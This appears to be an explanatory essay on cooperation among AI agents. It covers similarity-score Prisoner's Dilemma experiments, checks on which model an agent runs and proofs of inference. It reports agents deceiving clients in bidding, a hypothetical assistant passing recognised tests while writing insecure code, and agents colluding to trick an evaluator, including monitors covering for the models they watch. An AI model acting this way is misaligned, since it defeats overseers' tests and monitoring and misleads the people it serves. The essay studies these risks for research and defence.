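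The agents in these models follow rules from a designer or a training process. A language model can instead reason about what similarity implies. If it learns that its partner reasons similarly, it may conclude that the partner will probably make the same choice, and that cooperating therefore makes mutual cooperation more likely.

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what its partner will choose. According to evidential decision theory, the player should take that evidence into account. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the player should defect even against an exact copy of itself.

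In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. Before playing, each model read that its partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while GPT-4o chose largely at random and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

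Many of the models' written explanations contained a calculation. Suppose the partner has a chance s of making the same choice as the player and otherwise defects. A player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up c and gains b with probability s, so cooperation is worthwhile if

sb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule again, with the similarity score in place of relatedness. The threshold is 50% in this game and would be one third with b = 3 and c = 1.

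Kundu and colleagues used this reasoning to define an equilibrium in which no player gains by changing strategy if each partner would make the same change with probability s. When s is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When s is 1, everyone must play the shared strategy that is best for all of them.

The formula predicted some of the models' behaviour well. Raising b to 5 and then 10 lowers the threshold to 20% and then 10%, and with these values Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost all the time once scores reached 10 to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number made no real difference. The more reasoning Gemini did, the more sharply it switched at 50%. The models' explanations seldom mentioned the players' combined payoff, so the models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to earn more themselves.

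It predicted less well in a three-player game. The threshold there was also 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated no more than 42% of the time at any similarity score, and Claude didn't cooperate at all. Cooperation also fell when the prompt described how different the partner was instead of how similar, such as "30% different" rather than "70% similar". With that wording, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

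### Scores that mean nothing

A score from a test of moral judgement should probably count for more than one from a list of hobbies. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, using ten sources that ranged from decision-theory problems to career interests, and asked them to think hard about how relevant the source was, but this made little difference.

Two of the sources were pure chance. According to the prompt, an outside process had rolled dice or tossed coins for each agent, and the score was the share of outcomes that matched. Gemini and Claude responded much as they did to any other score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected as usual. Three models, including Gemini, had already cooperated in the first experiment when told only that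 a score existed but wasn't available.

The models may be less gullible than this suggests. After describing the dice or coins, the prompt included a direct statement that the partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to the model's own. A model that cooperated may have relied on that statement and disregarded the odd account of where the number came from. Either way, whoever writes the prompt can get a model to cooperate by making up a number.

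### Scores from real answers

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores for the five models from 150 questions on each of four tests. They either counted how often two models gave the same answer, or showed a model its partner's answers and reasoning and asked it how similar the two models were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. The table shows how much of the possible gain from mutual cooperation they achieved.

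| Source of the score | Matching answers | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 73% | 73% |
| **Personality questions** | 71% | 63% |
| **Decision-theory problems** | 43% | 55% |
| **Expert-level academic questions** | 2% | 62% |

In the last row, the models rated themselves as highly similar even though they seldom gave the same answers to the academic questions. They made these ratings without seeing their own answers, so they could not compare them with their partner's. They may have recognised a familiar style of reasoning, since their ratings were lower when they saw only the partner's answers, without the explanations.

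More cooperation doesn't necessarily mean a better score. In this game, each cooperative act takes 1 from the player and gives 2 to the partner, so the percentages in the table are also the percentages of decisions that were cooperative. They don't show whether cooperators met each other or were exploited.

GPT-5.4 mini made a fifth of the decisions. If it always defected, as it had at every score before, the other four must have cooperated about 91% of the time for the overall cooperation rate to reach the 73% in the first row. If they were as cooperative towards GPT as towards one another, GPT earned about 2.8 on average against them, and they earned about 0.1 against it. GPT's policy would therefore spread in an evolving population.

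This was hard to predict from the scores. Apart from the matching answers on the academic questions, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99%, including the pairs with GPT. So a model can agree with its partners about morality and personality and still make the opposite choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may behave differently. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Such models might respond more strongly to similarity scores, but they might also be better at detecting meaningless ones.

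### Shared reasoning or a shared name?

The simplest sign of similarity is that two agents run on the same model. Za, Panos and Cuheln tried to separate this from similarity in reasoning by telling agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues' summary, cooperation depended on whether an agent expected its partner to share its reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. That is the more sensible response, because two copies of a model can have different instructions from different users. A model's name can still have some influence, since in an earlier study of a repeated game, models changed how much they contributed when told they were playing against a model with their own name.

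How well a developer's name predicts a model's behavior depends on the developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models that played 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, Anthropic's models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so knowing only that a partner came from Google would have been little help in predicting its play. Google's Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, so even its own record up to then would have been misleading.

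Similarity inside the models may be a better guide. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared how language models represent information internally and had 276 pairs play eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more, but produced less novel and creative work. The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences in the models' performance. Models that represent a problem in the same way may coordinate more easily, so the result doesn't show that they cooperated because they recognised the similarity.

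Agents could also work out how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) studied language models that infer similarity from the full history of their earlier games with each other, or from how each played against the same computer-controlled characters. Kundu and colleagues point out that a history reveals more than a single score, because an agent can use it to build a detailed picture of its partner. A history records actual choices in a game, so it is more relevant than answers to a personality test. But like any record of past behaviour, it is weaker evidence when the stakes vary.

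### What a score has to measure

A score justifies cooperation if it would get worse when the partner became less cooperative. In the threshold example it had to, because the score depended on the same thresholds that determined what the policies did. Suppose that when a player cuts its cooperation by a small amount, the change in the score makes the partner cut its own by a fraction ρ of that amount. The player saves c and loses ρb for each unit of cooperation it withdraws, so cheating doesn't pay if

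ρb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, ρ must be more than one third. For a score based on 150 questions about other subjects, ρ could be zero, because a model could start defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing any of its answers. The score might have predicted cooperation well until then, but it would not keep the partner cooperative.

High similarity isn't enough by itself either, since two unconditional defectors are exactly alike. Claude and GPT sometimes reasoned that a 100% similar partner would also see that defection was the better choice. The case for cooperating depends on whether the partner has a policy of cooperating with agents like itself.

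One of the ten sources in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues comes close to measuring this. It compares what two models would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma at each possible similarity score, so it would have separated GPT-5.4 mini from the models that cooperate at high scores. The researchers described this test to the models but didn't use it to calculate the real scores. Doing so would be an obvious next experiment. A model could still pass the test by recognising it and answering as a cooperator would, then defect in the real game, so the score is reliable only if the partner can't tell the test from the real encounter or can't act on the difference.

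## What could make a marker on an AI system hard to fake?

A similarity score is only one thing an AI agent, or its owner, could check before cooperating with another agent. A marker is hard to fake if copying it takes a lot of resources, or if anyone who copied it would end up cooperating too.

| Feature | What a mimic has to reproduce | What that takes | Would the copy cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
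| **Stated values** | A few sentences | Almost nothing | Not necessarily |
| **Claimed model name** | The name | Almost nothing, unless someone checks | Not necessarily |
| **Record of test answers** | Good answers on the tests | Good behaviour, at least during tests | Only if it behaves the same way elsewhere |
| **Instructions or strategy text** | The text | Almost nothing, unless someone checks that the agent uses it | Mostly, if the agent follows the text |
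| **Source code and weights** | The files the agent runs on | Access to the files and hardware to run them | Yes, if its instructions are the same too |
| **Evidence that a given model produced an output** | The genuine computation | Running the genuine model | Only if that model's instructions make it cooperate |

The last column is mostly an inference from how the features work and from the evolutionary models. Experiments on AI systems have tested only parts of it.

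### From promises to code

Stated values are cheap talk, so a defector can state them as easily as a cooperator.

A record of good behaviour in tests is harder to copy, because the agent has to behave well to get it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned and would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1% of all tasks, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean record would be almost conclusive evidence that the assistant is not misaligned in this way.

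But this assumes the assistant behaves the same in tests as in real use. If a misaligned assistant recognised every test, it could pass them all, and the company would learn nothing. If it recognised 99 in every 100, only about ten tests would show its usual behaviour. It would then pass them all about 90% of the time, and a clean record would lower the chance that the assistant was misaligned only from 50% to 47.5%. Making the tests more realistic can therefore help more than adding more of them.

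An agent's instructions are closer to its policy. In Glass's tournament of written strategies, the language model that judged the games worked from the same text that opponents read, so a player who copied Mirror's text would also have shared as Mirror did. In other settings, an agent could show its partner one text and follow another, so the text is a good marker only if someone the partner trusts can confirm that the agent is using it.

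Source code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training, reveal more. As in program games, an exact copy of a cooperator with the same instructions is no threat, and the difficulty is judging agents that aren't exact copies. Access to weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find hidden behaviour, and selecting systems that a detector doesn't flag can make the detector less informative.

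### Selection without offspring

Training, developers and users all influence which kinds of AI agent become common. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score. Developers release the versions that do well in tests and drop the others. Users keep the agents that get results and may copy those agents' instructions. All three can reward only what someone observes or measures, so they may favour agents that merely look cooperative.

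The agents don't have to intend to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that evolved to look like crops because people pulled up the ones that didn't. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object but learned to look as if it was grasping it. In another experiment, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in the others. Slow replication in a check had presumably been good evidence of slow replication elsewhere until the researchers began selecting for it.

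Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied what happens when customers do the selecting. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, which had access to the profiles and counted false claims. The bidders were six language models from 2025. After bidding, each reflected on what had happened and revised its own instructions once.

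The table shows the results before and after this revision for agents whose instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max** | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| **GPT-5** | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
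| **Grok-4** | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

All six models won more often and deceived more, but they were already making false claims in at least 84% of sessions, so competition increased existing deception. The agents could also study their opponents' bids, so some of the extra wins may have come from better salesmanship rather than lies.

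Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty or deception as they revised their strategies. They then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Agents that hadn't revised their strategies won 11 to 22% of bids in those scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every bid with their deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67% with its honest one. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations.

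The agents guided towards honesty weren't very honest, though. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their strategies without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this to mean that honest agents need more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how truthful bidders would have done.

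They call deception evolutionarily stable, but they didn't test this. Each agent revised its strategy only once, and there was no population for honest agents to invade. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the job. In a real market, a dishonest bidder could lose later contracts by doing bad work. The study shows language models becoming more deceptive when they compete for a client who can't check their claims. The claim that deceptive agents would then displace honest ones is an inference from evolutionary models.

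### Which model is really answering?

A company that sells access to AI models can save money by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They examined eight models at each of three resellers and compared their answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. Passing the check also doesn't show that the reseller will keep using the same model.

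Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA. This made the models' answers about their identity much less accurate. Even without such a prompt, models seldom gave correct technical details such as their size.

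Better audits check patterns that are harder to change. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of replies came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one test, where the substitute was an older version of the advertised model served by the developer, it almost never detected the substitution, but it did so 69% of the time when another company served the same version.

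Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, identify models by their choice of tools. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as different calendar services, and record which one it picks. With 1,000 requests per model, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. When the researchers added system prompts like those a seller might use, the test gave false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests based on the models' text.

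Someone who has the advertised model's weights can also repeat the computation, though rounding can make the results differ slightly even if nobody has cheated. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even when set to always choose the most likely word. Their method uses the same random seed as the provider, which makes over 98% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) match exactly. It detected a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But the checker needs both the weights and the seed, which sellers of secret models are unlikely to share.

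### Signatures and proofs

In hardware attestation, a specialised chip signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote partner can check the signature without having the model's weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running models in this protected mode reduced output by about 1 to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30 to 40% on poorly configured ones. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in low figures. They didn't test whether the protection was secure.

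Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 chips don't encrypt their memory or the links between chips, but the next generation does.

Cryptographic proofs don't rely on a chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words without revealing them. The provider can later prove that a reply is consistent with the commitment.

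For a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, each proof took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore relies on proving at most about 1% of replies, chosen at random. If a mimic gains 1 each time it uses a different model, a 1% check deters it only if the penalty for being caught is more than 100. At the default setting, the proof also tolerates errors in almost half of the computation. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

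Other systems are faster but often guarantee less. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than those of an earlier system, zkLLM, after adjusting for model size and text length. Some of that gain came from better hardware, and unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a check that takes the provider about 0.1 seconds, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM. The check detected 96% of deviations in tests but doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct.

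*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the provider's work from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by replacing cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how models behave. Proofs can also cover more than one reply. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) produced a proof covering a coding assistant's whole run in about 100 seconds and checked it in 0.28 seconds.

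### Why identity isn't conduct

Knowing which model runs an agent isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are identical only if they have the same underlying model, compression, surrounding software and instructions. Most owners write their own instructions, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Kimi-K2 decided to stop deceiving 60% of the time when Ying and colleagues guided it towards honesty, and decided to deceive more effectively 90% of the time when they guided it towards deception.

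A good identity check may be especially bad at revealing such differences. The tool-choice test identifies models well because added instructions seldom change which calendar a model picks. For the same reason, its result gives little evidence of whether the owner has told the agent to cheat.

If a cooperator and a defector run on the same model, even a perfect check of which model an agent runs on will accept both equally often, so it can't sustain cooperation, however common cooperators are. Nothing ties a model's name to cooperation. In clumping yeast, by contrast, the same protein marks the cells and holds them together.

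A model's name can still be informative if its default behaviour is cooperative and most owners don't change it. The evolutionary models suggest that the name could become less informative once agents start rewarding it, because owners who want their agents to defect would then have a reason to choose that model. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Identity checks are more useful when combined with other evidence. Song's proofs keep an agent's hidden prompts secret, so a partner can't tell whether the prompts are cooperative, only whether they have changed. If an agent has done well in tests under one commitment, a proof can show that the agent now replying has the same weights and hidden prompts. A mimic would then have to pass the tests with the same prompts it uses to defect, which is much harder than switching prompts after the tests. The tests would still have to be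 realistic.

### When people don't want AIs to cooperate

Sometimes people need AI agents not to cooperate with each other. Some safety methods have one model criticise or monitor another, and they fail if the monitor covers for the other model. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent has an incentive to report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation amounts to collusion. A marker that helps cooperators find each other would then help them collude against people.

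Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The reports are evidence that AI agents can collude, but not that these agents used a marker to recognise each other.

One solution is to limit what agents can learn about one another. Designers could try to keep transparency below the thresholds that Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations of simple programs. But cooperation didn't always increase with transparency in those simulations, so reducing transparency might sometimes make collusion easier. Language models may also need very little information to cooperate, since some did so based on meaningless similarity scores.

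People can also inspect agents without letting the agents inspect each other. An auditor could check which model a monitor runs on and what its instructions are, and withhold the results from the model being monitored. This wouldn't work for agents that trade on behalf of different owners, because the agents or their owners need some of this information to decide whom to trust. The right amount of transparency between agents therefore depends on whether their cooperation would help or harm people.

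A third option is to reward agents more for reporting each other, which increases what they give up by staying silent (c). With b = 3 and c = 1, collusion can persist among agents that nearly all collude if they accept fellow colluders more than 1.5 times as often as agents that would report them. If a larger reward raises c to 2, they have to accept fellow colluders more than 3 times as often. This is an inference from the evolutionary model. A larger reward might also encourage false reports.
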